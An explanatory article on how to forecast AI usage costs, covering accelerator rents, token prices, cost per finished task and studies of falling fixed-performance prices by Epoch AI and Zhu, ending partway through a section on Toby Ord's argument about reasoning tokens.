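# Forecasting the end of falling AI costs: compute prices, memory, electricity and what a fixed budget can buy

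## What a fixed AI budget buys, and what it would mean for prices to stop falling

Large language models produce text, computer code and other output on request. Most organisations that use one pay a provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, according to the amount of text the model processes. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the price of a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that in 2026 the price of model output fell while the rent on the chips that produce it rose. Investors treat both prices as measures of AI demand. Anyone planning AI spending for the next few years needs to know how the two can move in opposite directions, and whether rising chip rents will eventually stop the fall in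 the price of using models.

### From a contract to a bill

Suppose a small company wants a model to check a 9,000-word supply contract for missing or unusual clauses. Software first splits the text into tokens, the units providers use to measure and bill usage. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so the contract is about 12,000 tokens. The model processes these, then generates its answer one token at a time. Many current models also generate long intermediate reasoning before the answer, and those tokens add to the bill. If the reasoning and answer together take 8,000 tokens, one attempt uses 20,000.

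Running a trained model in this way is called inference. Training is the earlier process in which a developer adjusts the model's parameters, billions of internal numbers, until its output becomes useful. Training a leading model can take tens of thousands of processors running for weeks or months, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, an interview with the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim. One contract check takes a tiny fraction of that computation, but the total work of inference grows with every user and request. Heim points out that if ten times more people use AI ten times more heavily, providers need close to a hundred times more computing power.

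Both kinds of work run on accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic that AI requires. The best known are NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A provider can buy accelerators or rent them by the hour. In mid-October 2026, an hour on an H100, an NVIDIA accelerator from 2022, cost $2.74 in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). A fair round figure is therefore $3 an hour.

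The price of a chip, or of an hour's use of it, means little unless we also know how much work the chip does. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's leading accelerator cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but that the later chip performed seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

Price is what the buyer pays, and cost is what the provider spends to supply the service. The price can be well above or well below the cost. Heim notes that a heavy user on a flat $20 monthly subscription often consumes more computing than $20 can buy, so the price is below the cost. Billing by the token ties price more closely to cost, but token prices still vary a great deal from model to model. Anthropic charges $50 for a million output tokens from Claude Fable, ten times its rate for the weaker Haiku 4.5, according to *commodifying thinking*, an essay on the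 forum LessWrong. At those rates, the buyer would pay 40 cents for the 8,000 tokens of reasoning and answer with Fable and 4 cents with Haiku, before any charge for the contract itself.

### The cost of a finished task

What the company wants is a contract that someone has no need to check again, and the model may fail on the first try. The following identity connects the rent on an accelerator to the cost of one acceptable result:

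**cost per finished task = (price of an accelerator-hour ÷ tokens per accelerator-hour) × tokens per attempt × attempts per success × the provider's markup**

The "cost" on the left-hand side is what the buyer spends on model use, including failed attempts. The part in brackets is what the provider spends on accelerator time per token. Tokens per accelerator-hour depend on the chip, the size of the model, the software that runs it and how many users the provider can serve at once.

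Attempts per success depend on reliability. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the average number of attempts is 1/*p*, so a model that gets four contracts in five right needs 1.25 attempts. (The assumption is generous. A model that misreads an odd clause once may well misread it again.)

The markup is the price divided by the cost of accelerator time. Revenue above that cost has to cover staff, research, idle machines and profit, and the markup is below 1 when the provider charges less than that cost. Competition pushes the markup down, and Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, expect little markup on open-weight models, whose parameters are public, because any company with accelerators can offer them.

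With round numbers, the contract check works out as follows.

| Term | Value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an accelerator-hour | $3 | |
| Tokens per accelerator-hour | 3 million | $1 per million tokens |
| Tokens per attempt | 20,000 | 2 cents per attempt |
| Attempts per success | 1.25 | 2.5 cents per success |
| Provider's markup | 2 | 5 cents per finished task |

Dividing a budget by the cost per finished task gives the number of tasks it buys, so $1,000 buys 20,000 checked contracts. All of these values except the rent are illustrative, but the implied price of $2 per million tokens is realistic. An index from the data company Silicon Data tracks token prices, giving more weight to the models customers use most. It peaked at $2.07 per million tokens in May 2026 and fell below $1 in October, according to Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*.

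The calculation treats all tokens alike, but providers usually charge much less for cached tokens, which they have stored from an earlier step and need not process again. It also leaves out the cost of the buyer's own staff. If an employee who costs $60 an hour spends one minute checking each result, that adds $1 per result, twenty times the cost of the model. Cheaper tokens would then make almost no difference to the total cost.

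Because the terms multiply, token prices can fall while rents rise if changes in the other terms more than offset the higher rent. Suppose that over a year the rent rises 20%, to $3.60 an hour, while better software raises output by half, to 4.5 million tokens an hour. The provider's accelerator cost then falls from $1 to 80 cents per million tokens. If competition also cuts the markup from 2 to 1.5, the buyer's price falls 40%, from $2 to $1.20 per million tokens.

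Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long jobs in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year before. Thinner markups, by contrast, can't keep lowering prices for long. A provider that has cut its markup to 1 can't cut it further without selling below the cost of its accelerators, so any further fall in price has to come from the other terms.

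A lower token price also doesn't always reach the buyer in full. If the company switches to a newer model that uses 40,000 tokens on the same contract, the task costs 4.8 cents at the new price of $1.20 per million tokens, compared with 5 cents at the old price of $2.

### Spending the budget on training

The company could spend $600 of its $1,000 on training a small open-weight model further, using contracts that its lawyers have already checked. If the small model then does the job for 1 cent instead of 5, the remaining $400 for inference buys 40,000 checks, twice as many as before. At a saving of 4 cents per contract, it takes 15,000 contracts to earn back the $600, so a company with only 5,000 to check would spend less without the training.

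AI developers face the same choice on a far larger scale, since an accelerator used for research can't serve customers at the same time. Heim cites reports that about 60% of computing went to research and development. Developers have also spent more on training even as computing has become cheaper. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Those rates imply that a dollar bought roughly 1.4 times as much training computation each year as it had the year before.

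### Three ways for the decline to end

Someone who predicts "the end of falling AI prices" could mean any of three things. The fall might slow, so that AI still gets cheaper every year but by less. The price might reach a floor and stay there, or it might rise. Suppose $1,000 buys 20,000 contract checks today. If the price falls tenfold over the next year, the same sum will buy 200,000. If the fall slows and the price only halves, it will buy 40,000. If the price stays at a floor, it will still buy 20,000, and if the price rises by 25%, it will buy 16,000.

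There is already good evidence that the price of a given performance level falls more slowly as that level ages. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches the level, and at 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium, which competition and better technology then erode. The market as a whole need not be slowing, because new, higher levels keep appearing and their prices start their own steep fall. A forecaster who tracks the price of a single benchmark score for three years should expect it to fall more slowly over time, even if the industry's progress is steady.

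AI prices have a floor only if something that engineers and competitors cannot remove stops them from falling further. One candidate is model size. Developers make cheap models partly by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that a model below some number of parameters is probably too small for strong general agentic work, however well developers distil it. Another candidate is the cost of electricity. In Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026), an unnamed industry insider claimed that the token prices of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were approaching the cost of the electricity needed to generate the tokens. That is weak evidence, and chips that produce more tokens from the same electricity would lower this floor.

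A floor is also hard to recognise in advance. Suppose a price starts at $1 and has a floor of 1 cent, and the part above the floor falls tenfold every year. The price falls 9.2-fold in the first year, close to the tenfold fall it would show without a floor, then 5.5-fold, 1.8-fold and 1.1-fold in the next three years. For about the first two years, the data would look much the same if the fall were slowing without a floor.

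Prices could rise because accelerator time becomes more expensive or because markups grow, and the rise might not appear in any price list. A subscriber who gets half as much work done for the same $20 is paying twice as much per task. In late March 2026, Scientific American reported, some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's Claude models reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, and Anthropic told subscribers that sessions would use up their limits faster at peak hours. Heim thinks AI companies, for now, would rather ration use than raise prices.

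Each of these outcomes can hold for one price and not for another. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the cost of running models on standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of five to ten a year, while the price of running the most advanced models rose by a factor of three to eighteen a year because those models were bigger and used more reasoning.

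Whether prices are rising or falling therefore depends on what the buyer needs. If last year's level of performance is good enough for supply contracts, a fivefold fall in price would take the small company's 5-cent check to 1 cent. In the same year, a law firm that insists on the best model available could go from paying 5 cents per check to paying 15 cents, even at the bottom of the range that Gundlach and colleagues found.

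How fast prices fall also depends on which level of performance is held fixed. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. A buyer whose needs were already cheap to meet would have missed most of the decline.

Whether AI prices are still falling also depends on the unit of sale. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that token prices, adjusted for model quality, fell by about 52% a year (0.73 log points) over 2025 and 2026. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because models that reason at length used more tokens.

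A forecast should therefore begin by stating whether it concerns the price of a token, a fixed level of performance, the best model or a finished task. The forecaster should then work out which terms of the identity have lowered that price and how much further each can lower it. The forecaster also has to check whether there will be enough memory, electricity and accelerators, since a shortage of any of them can raise the price of accelerator time. Finally, the forecaster puts the projected terms back into the identity, with a high and a low value for each uncertain one, and divides the budget by the result to get a range for the number of tasks.

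## How to measure the price of a given level of performance

Most headline figures about falling AI prices refer to a fixed-performance price, the lowest price at which any available model reaches a stated score on a benchmark. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks with known answers. To estimate the trend, researchers choose a benchmark and a score, record what a buyer pays per question for each model, keep the cheapest model that reaches the score at each date, and fit an exponential trend to those prices. Two careful people using this method on the same data can still get quite different yearly rates of decline.

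### A worked example with six models

*LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, 2025) applied an early version of this method to six benchmarks. The data Epoch AI published with the study include a short series for GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science. The series tracks the price of reaching 33%, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4. Five later models each set a new low price for reaching that score.

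| Release date | Model | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | 33% |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | 50% |
| 26 February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | 36% |
| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 33% |
| 10 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 39% |
| 13 December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 53% |

A price that follows an exponential trend falls by the same percentage in every period, which makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The line that best fits these six points falls about 40-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reported. Comparing only the first and last prices gives a 312-fold fall in 21 months, or about 27-fold a year. The fitted rate is higher because the line starts at $53, well above the price of GPT-4, and ends at 8 cents, below the price of Phi 4. A fitted line depends less on any single model because it uses every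 record, but six points are few, and the actual price moved in steps.

The choice of score also affects the measured price. GPQA Diamond offers four answers to each question, so guessing alone earns about 25%, and 33% is a low threshold. Claude 3 Haiku only just met it. If Haiku had scored one point lower, the recorded price would have stayed at $6 for another six weeks instead of falling twelvefold in a week. Scores also vary between runs and between testers. When Epoch AI ran a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 times on this exam, the average was 55%, give or take 3 points, while Anthropic had reported 65%. A forecaster should take all the scores from one tester and check that the trend looks similar at scores a few points higher and lower.

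Adamczewski used the price per token, which ignores how many tokens a model needs to answer. The price per question takes this into account:

**price per question = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price**

The price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model uses to complete a test, including those in its intermediate reasoning. This omission mattered less in early 2025 than it would now. A methods note from Epoch AI, quoted on the blog Simian Words, compares the price per token with the price of running the whole test for six trends. In the trend with the largest gap, the price per token fell 400-fold per year, while the price of running the whole test fell 200-fold.

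If researchers keep only the cheapest model and record each new low without rechecking the old ones, their price series can flatten but can't rise. When the provider of the cheapest model withdraws it or doubles its price, buyers pay more, but the series stays at its old low. To detect a rise, the forecaster has to look up current prices at every date and drop models that are no longer on sale.

The measure must also define when a model counts as available. OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June 2026, but at first only to a small group of partners, according to the announcement quoted by Willison (2026). Most buyers couldn't have paid the new price that day.

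### Epoch AI's September 2026 study

Roodman and his co-author Luke Emberson applied the method to five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, and they counted the price per question. Over three years, the price of a given score fell by an average of 47% a quarter. A fall of 47% leaves 53% of the price, and after four quarters 0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 leaves 0.079, or about a thirteenth. In general:

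**yearly factor = 1 ÷ (1 − quarterly fall)⁴**

Modest differences in quarterly price declines compound into large differences over a year. Roodman and Bye report that the price fell by 39–43% a quarter for games and by 50–52% for mathematics. Those rates are equivalent to 7- to 10-fold and 16- to 19-fold declines a year.

Prices also fell less steadily than an average implies. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, prices changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026). A forecaster looking just before the drop could have concluded that the decline was over, so several flat months on one benchmark are poor evidence that prices have stopped falling.

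### From 30 cents to a twenty-fifth of a cent

The study's best-known example concerns a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. Roodman and Bye put the price of reaching it at 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 and at $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in the GPT-5.6 family, just under 18 months later. They calculate a 725-fold fall. (The rounded prices give 750.)

It isn't clear whether they mean o3 or o3-mini. They date the model to 31 January 2025, and *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) also places the example in January. But OpenAI released only o3-mini that day, and the full o3 followed on 16 April. The price fits the full model better. At launch prices, 30 cents bought about 7,500 output tokens from o3, a plausible amount of reasoning for one hard question. It bought about 68,000 from o3-mini, far more than such a question should need.

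TechSpot gives the study's main threshold on this exam as 81.25%, while the example gives 75%. The two figures could describe the same level, because a model that knows the answers to 75% of four-choice questions and guesses the rest will get 81.25% right on average. OpenAI reported about 83% for o3 and just under 80% for o3-mini at its highest setting, so the full o3 again seems the likelier candidate, listed with the wrong release date.

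The $0.0004 price also needs checking. Luna launched at $6 per million output tokens, so $0.0004 would have bought only 67 of them, before any charge for reading the question. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced an 80% cut in Luna's price on 30 July 2026. At the new rate of $1.20 per million, $0.0004 buys 333 output tokens, enough for a short piece of reasoning, so the example almost certainly uses the reduced price. Without this fivefold cut, the price would have fallen 145-fold.

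These details affect the yearly rate calculated from the example. A 725-fold fall between 31 January 2025 and 30 July 2026 is about 83-fold a year. If the starting point was April 2025, the rate is about 170-fold a year. Both rates are far above the study's average of 13-fold, because the example begins when the score was new and expensive and ends just after a large price cut. The example shows how far a price can fall in a favourable case, but it would be a bad basis for a forecast.

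### Why the age of a performance level matters

The study's most useful finding for a forecaster is that the price of a given level of performance falls more slowly as that level gets older. The price falls 75-fold a year when the level is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later, equivalent to quarterly falls of 66% and 32%.

The price of a new level of performance falls less than 75-fold in its first year, because the 75-fold rate holds only at one moment and the decline is already slowing. If the rate declines linearly (in log points) between the two measurements, the price falls about 37-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second. The following table compares this path with two simpler forecasts, all starting from a price of $1.

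| Forecast | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| New level, with the fall slowing from 66% to 32% a quarter | 2.7 cents | 0.28 cents |
| Average rate of 47% a quarter | 7.9 cents | 0.62 cents |
| Level already two years old, steady fall of 32% a quarter | 21 cents | 4.6 cents |

Both levels start at $1, but after two years the old one costs 16 times as much as the new one. A forecaster should therefore find out when a model first did the job well enough before applying the 13-fold average. If a company has used AI to sort its email since 2024, most of the steep decline in price has already happened. For work that became possible only last month, the steep decline is probably still to come.

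The same pattern helps to explain why Epoch AI's earlier estimates varied so widely. In March 2025, Adamczewski found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. A rate close to the top of that range, for the score that GPT-4o reached on GPQA Diamond, is based on four models over seven months. The price fell 62-fold in that time, from $7.50 to 12 cents per million tokens, which becomes roughly 900-fold a year only if the trend continues for the full year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were all recent and might not last. The later average of 13-fold, close to the bottom of the old range, suggests that the warning was right, although the two studies measured prices differently.

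If the slowing comes from the loss of early premiums, as Roodman and Bye suggest, companies facing more competition should cut the prices of existing models by more than their own costs have fallen. OpenAI's price cut for Luna, only three weeks after launch, is a good test. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) links the timing to pressure from cheap Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI credited greater efficiency, but the engineering work described in a passage Willison quotes reduced the cost of serving its models by 20%. If Luna's costs fell by no more than that, its markup shrank to a quarter of what it had been. OpenAI did not change the price of Sol, the strongest model in the family.

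The Luna cut shows that competition can remove a large margin quickly. But it is weaker evidence for the explanation than it first appears, because Luna was not the first model at its level. OpenAI said that Luna matched the leading models of a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut*. Cuts this large also seem rare, since Zhu found that the posted price of an unchanged model fell by only about 10% a year. In the GPT-4 series above, every new low price came from a different model. A new rival can undercut a premium, but it may also be cheaper to run, and we can't separate the two effects using price data alone.

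Changes in model size could also explain the same facts. The first model to reach a score is often its developer's largest, and a year later a much smaller model can do as well. Shrinking a very large model saves more money than shrinking one that is already small, so the fall in price would slow even if nobody had ever charged a premium.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If vanishing premiums cause the slowing, the 4.7-fold rate reflects the underlying improvement in technology and could continue for years. If developers are running out of ways to shrink the models, the rate should keep dropping in a performance level's third and fourth years. The study's main data begin in 2023, so few levels are old enough to show which explanation is right. The GPT-4 series weakly supports the second, since the price fell from $37.50 to 13 cents in 14 months and then by one cent in the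 next seven.

### Comparison with electricity, batteries and DNA sequencing

Roodman and Bye conclude that the price of AI has fallen faster than that of any other transformative technology they examined, four times faster than DNA sequencing and 54 times faster than electricity. These ratios compare compound rates, which are easiest to understand as the time each price took to halve. The table combines the ratios with the periods given by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

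| Technology | Period | How many times faster AI fell | Approximate time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed score | 2021–2026 | | 3.3 months |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2022 | 4 | 13 months |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 6 | 20 months |
| Lithium batteries | 1991–2024 | 18 | 5 years |
| Electricity | 1892–1973 | 54 | 15 years |

The comparison favours AI in one respect, because AI benchmark scores are only a few years old and Roodman and Bye find that prices fall fastest when a score is new. The electricity series follows the same product, a kilowatt-hour, from 1892 to 1973. The AI figures from before 2023 are also estimates, as TechSpot points out. But even the slower rate for two-year-old scores is more than twice the average for DNA sequencing, so AI would still rank first.

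The comparison can't be used to predict how long AI prices will keep falling. Computing prices fell throughout their 61-year series, but much more slowly. At 13-fold a year, AI prices would fall by more in eleven years than computing prices did in all 61. None of the technologies compared with AI sustained a decline that fast for decades.

### Three objections to the method

Nils Lehr, a reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's summary, objected that investors have allowed AI companies to sell at a loss, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy. A subsidy lowers the price, but it has to keep growing for the price to keep falling. If a provider goes from charging twice its costs to charging half of them, the price drops fourfold once, while a 13-fold yearly fall adds up to about 2,000-fold over three years. Subsidies of that size would account for only about six and a half months of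 the decline. They matter more for future prices, which would rise fourfold if the provider returned to its old markup.

Training towards benchmarks is a more serious problem. Developers know which tests buyers look at, and test questions can leak into training data. If this helps small, cheap models more than large ones, a cheap model crosses the threshold before it is as good as the expensive model it replaces, which distorts the fixed-performance price. Epoch AI has acknowledged that this may be happening, since small distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks and seem more brittle in other uses.

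When Zhu left out benchmarks with signs of contamination, the ranking of models barely changed, but the estimated yearly price change moved by 0.49 log points, a factor of about 1.6. A price index depends on the distances between models, which can change while their ranking stays the same. If an error of that size exaggerated Epoch AI's result, the true fall would be about 8-fold a year instead of 13-fold. The slower fall for games is consistent with the objection, since developers have more reason to train for mathematics than for chess puzzles, but it is also consistent with faster real progress in mathematics.

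The last objection is that answering benchmark questions is different from the work businesses pay for. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's summary argued that a business also pays for retries, checking and the person who approves the result, and expected the price of finished work to fall much more slowly. Roodman and Bye accept that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy, but they think their figures are reasonably representative.

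Two estimates for broader tasks are at least as high. OpenAI says a task that cost $1 with the leading models of a year earlier costs about 6 cents with Luna, a 17-fold fall. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* uses measurements by the testing company Artificial Analysis to estimate that the price per task falls about 30-fold a year. But OpenAI was advertising its own product, and neither estimate includes the wages of the people who check the work.

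A buyer who wants a more relevant figure can apply the four steps to its own work. The company with supply contracts to check could set aside 50 old ones whose unusual clauses its lawyers have already marked. Each time a cheaper model appears, the company would run it on all 50, count how many it gets right and record the bill. Developers are unlikely to have trained on private contracts, and the pass mark would be the standard the company needs. Fifty contracts give only a rough score. If a model gets 80% right, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the company would need several hundred contracts to tell two similar models apart.

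## Why token prices can fall while a finished task costs as much as before

The cost of a finished task is the price of one attempt multiplied by the number of attempts needed to get an acceptable result. *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026), an analysis by the financial data company PitchBook, compares leading models on this basis.

Each attempt uses input tokens as well as the tokens in the model's reasoning and answer. Input tokens are easy to underestimate when the model works as an agent, taking many steps and using tools such as a search engine. The model keeps no memory between steps, so the software resends the whole history each time.

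Suppose an agent checks the 12,000-token supply contract in ten steps. At each step the model writes 1,000 tokens and a tool returns another 1,000, so each input is 2,000 tokens longer than the last. The ten inputs add up to 210,000 tokens, although the contract and the tool results together contain only about 22,000. The price tracker *LLM Pricing Trends 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those prices, the input costs $1.05 and the output 25 cents. A model that read the contract once and wrote the same 10,000 tokens would cost 31 cents in total.

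Caching removes much of this difference. If the provider charges a tenth of the usual price for history it has already processed, the ten-step check costs 49 cents instead of $1.30. But long jobs still become expensive quickly, because each extra step lengthens every later input. Going from ten steps to twenty nearly triples the total input, to 620,000 tokens.

Failed attempts then multiply the whole amount. PitchBook's sample task uses 60,000 input and 12,000 output tokens, which would cost 60 cents per attempt with Opus 4.8. Three attempts with a model at a quarter of the price would cost 45 cents, so that model would still be cheaper on tokens alone. PitchBook's argument that it is no cheaper if it needs three tries holds when an employee has to check every attempt. At $1 per check, the cheaper model costs $3.45 per success, while the 60-cent model costs $1.60 if it succeeds the first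 time.

### A lower token price and the same bill

In June 2026 Anthropic retired Claude 4 Opus, which cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, and offered Opus 4.8 as the replacement at a third of those prices. The table applies both price lists to PitchBook's sample task. The last column assumes the new model uses three times as many tokens.

| | Claude 4 Opus | Opus 4.8, same tokens | Opus 4.8, three times the tokens |
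|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 60,000 | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Output tokens | 12,000 | 12,000 | 36,000 |
| Input cost | $0.90 | $0.30 | $0.90 |
| Output cost | $0.90 | $0.30 | $0.90 |
| Cost per attempt | $1.80 | $0.60 | $1.80 |

The tracker lists savings of up to 67% from switching, but a buyer saves that much only if the number of tokens stays the same. If tokens per task triple, the higher use cancels out the lower price. If only the output tokens triple, because the model reasons for longer about the same documents, an attempt costs $1.20 and the buyer keeps half of the saving.

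The extra tokens may also make the model more reliable. If the old model succeeded 80% of the time and the new one succeeds 95% of the time, the cost per success falls from $2.25 to $1.89, even though the new model uses three times as many tokens. A buyer who compares only the cost per attempt would miss this saving.

Token use can easily differ threefold between current models. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) cites measurements by Artificial Analysis, which ran Claude Opus 5.5 on its benchmarks. At the highest effort setting, which lets the model reason longest, Opus 5.5 used 218 million output tokens, almost three times as many as the median model, and cost about $10 per task. At the lowest setting, it used about a tenth as many tokens. The buyer's choice of setting can therefore change the bill more than most price cuts do.

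Models with low token prices can also cost more per task. The newsletter The Signal (2026) reported in August on a test by AlphaSense, which sells financial research tools, using 246 financial-analysis tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 cost two to three times as much per token as the Chinese model Kimi K3, but less in total to complete the tasks. Kimi K3 must have used at least two to three times as many tokens, unless the models differed greatly in their mix of input and output.

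### How Zhu measures the price of quality

These comparisons cover a few models. Zhu's index covers much more of the market, with 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers between February 2024 and August 2026. Most of the prices come from archived web pages.

The simplest way to build such an index is to follow each model's price while it is on sale. Statistical agencies usually measure software prices this way, but the method misses improvements that come from new products. Suppose a model costs $5 all year, and in June a rival launches an equally good one for $2. The index does not change, because the first model still costs $5.

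To include new models, Zhu needs a measure of quality that works across all of them. No benchmark covers every model, so Zhu combines 4,605 scores from 64 benchmarks and estimates a single capability number for each of 782 models:

**log(share right ÷ share wrong) = discrimination × (capability − difficulty) + error**

Each benchmark has a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Zhu sets the scale by giving GPQA Diamond a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. A model with a capability of 0 should then score 50% on GPQA Diamond, and models with capabilities of 1 and 2 should score 73% and 88%.

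A second equation relates price to capability:

**log(price) = constant + gradient × capability + month effect**

The gradient measures how much more sellers charge for a more capable model. The month effect is the change in price at constant capability. The gradient changes over time, so Zhu estimates the equation over overlapping 13-month windows and links the results into one series.

Zhu finds that prices fell by about 7% a year (0.07 log points) when the index follows the same models from January 2025 to July 2026. Adjusted for quality, they fell by 40% (0.51 log points, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.89). All of the adjusted decline comes from better models, and the average list price of the models on sale did not fall.

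These figures replace those in the study's first version, from September 2026, which put the two declines at 0.10 and 0.73 log points. That version included August 2026, the only month for which Zhu took prices mainly from live web pages. The index dropped sharply that month, but the median price of the 203 models priced in both July and August did not change. Zhu attributed the drop to the change of source and ended the main series in July.

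The revised decline was also uneven. Two of the 18 monthly changes account for half of it, and the index did not fall over the last seven months. This doesn't show that the decline has ended, because the margin of error for those months includes a fall of 0.19 log points, or about 0.33 log points a year.

A second index shows the same pattern, with a faster fall. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that quality-adjusted prices fell by about 70% a year between February 2024 and October 2026. A version that tracks the same models and gives more weight to heavily used ones rose by about 11% a year, because two popular models became more expensive after launching at low prices. Weighting may explain part of the gap between the two quality-adjusted estimates. In a check on 56 models in 2025, weighting models by traffic steepened Zhu's estimated decline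 from 1.94 to 3.07 log points a year.

### What happened when Zhu dropped suspect benchmarks

Zhu's capability scale depends on ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. The natural way to test for contamination is to compare models from before and after a benchmark's publication, since only the later ones could have seen the questions. Seven of the ten benchmarks are older than nearly every model in the data, so there are few, if any, earlier models to compare.

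Zhu therefore grouped models by year of release and looked for benchmarks on which one group scored higher or lower than its overall capability predicted. Six of the nine benchmarks Zhu could test this way showed such a difference. Contamination is a plausible cause, but models from different years also differ in other ways.

In the first version of the study, dropping these six benchmarks produced the shift of 0.49 log points. In the revised version, dropping them slows the measured fall in prices by 0.40 or 0.51 log points a year, depending on how the calculation handles errors in the capability estimates. Under the treatment Zhu chose before seeing the results, the fall slows by only 0.17 log points a year, with an interval that includes zero.

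Removing the six benchmarks changes the estimate mainly by lowering the gradient, the price difference associated with each standard deviation, from 1.00 log point to 0.48. The models on sale still improved by about 1.5 standard deviations in 18 months. The index multiplies the two figures, so it values that improvement at about 0.7 log points instead of 1.5, a difference of about half a log point a year. Depending on the benchmarks and the treatment of error, Zhu's yearly decline ranges from 0.34 to 0.89 log points, or from 29% to 59%, and that range is a better basis for a forecast than any single estimate.

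Zhu has also withdrawn the first version's finding that the price per completed task had stopped falling. Three versions of the calculation now give a rise of 0.31 log points a year, a rise of 0.79 and a fall of 0.48, and all three intervals include zero. The main problem is that Artificial Analysis measured each model's token use only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply that count to all the earlier months. Higher token use can cancel a price cut, as the Opus example shows, but Zhu's data can't show whether this has happened across the market.

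### Why the two main estimates differ so much

Prices that fall by 0.51 log points a year fall about 1.7-fold, and even the original figure of 0.73 is only a 2.1-fold fall. Epoch AI (2026) puts the yearly fall at thirteenfold. Most of this difference probably comes from which offers each study counts.

If ten equally good models each cost $10 and a new $1 model replaces one of them during the year, the cheapest price falls tenfold. The average, calculated in logs as Zhu does, falls only 21%, from $10 to $7.94, because the other nine models still cost $10. Epoch AI tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score, while Zhu tracks listed offers across the whole range of quality.

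The studies also use different units and periods. Zhu's main index measures the price per token since 2025, while Epoch AI measures the price per question since 2023, so a model that reasons with fewer tokens lowers only Epoch AI's figure. Zhu's task data include only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest prices between April 2025 and July 2026, which is too few to test the thirteenfold estimate.

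For the company that pays 5 cents to check a supply contract, the right figure depends on how it buys.

| How the company buys | Yearly fall | Price of a check after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the same model | 0.07 log points | 4.7 cents |
| Moves to a typical new offer of equal quality | 0.51 log points | 3.0 cents |
| Always switches to the cheapest model that passes | Thirteenfold | 0.4 cents |

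The first two rows assume that tokens and attempts per task stay the same. The last row assumes that the cheapest model on a benchmark also does well on the company's contracts, and it leaves out the cost of testing and switching. Zhu's index is better for adjusting economic statistics or measuring how much offers have improved in general, while Epoch AI's estimate is better for estimating what a determined buyer could pay.

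Neither study measures average spending per token, which also changes when customers move between cheap and expensive models. *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that this average rose almost 20% in May 2026 and fell 13.6% in July at Vercel, a company that routes requests to many models.

### Ord's case that longer reasoning is a lasting cost

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that recent progress in AI depends heavily on using more tokens. In *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in May 2025, he discussed an extreme case, the preview version of OpenAI's o3. To solve one visual puzzle, the model made 1,024 separate attempts, each about as long as a 50-page paper, and the system chose the most common answer. This cost over $1,000 per puzzle, while Ord thought a person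 would solve one for less than $5.

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. This training can improve a model's answers at a given length, and it can also teach the model to make good use of much longer answers. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the two effects by comparing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier Sonnet 3.5, which Ord assumed was its starting point.

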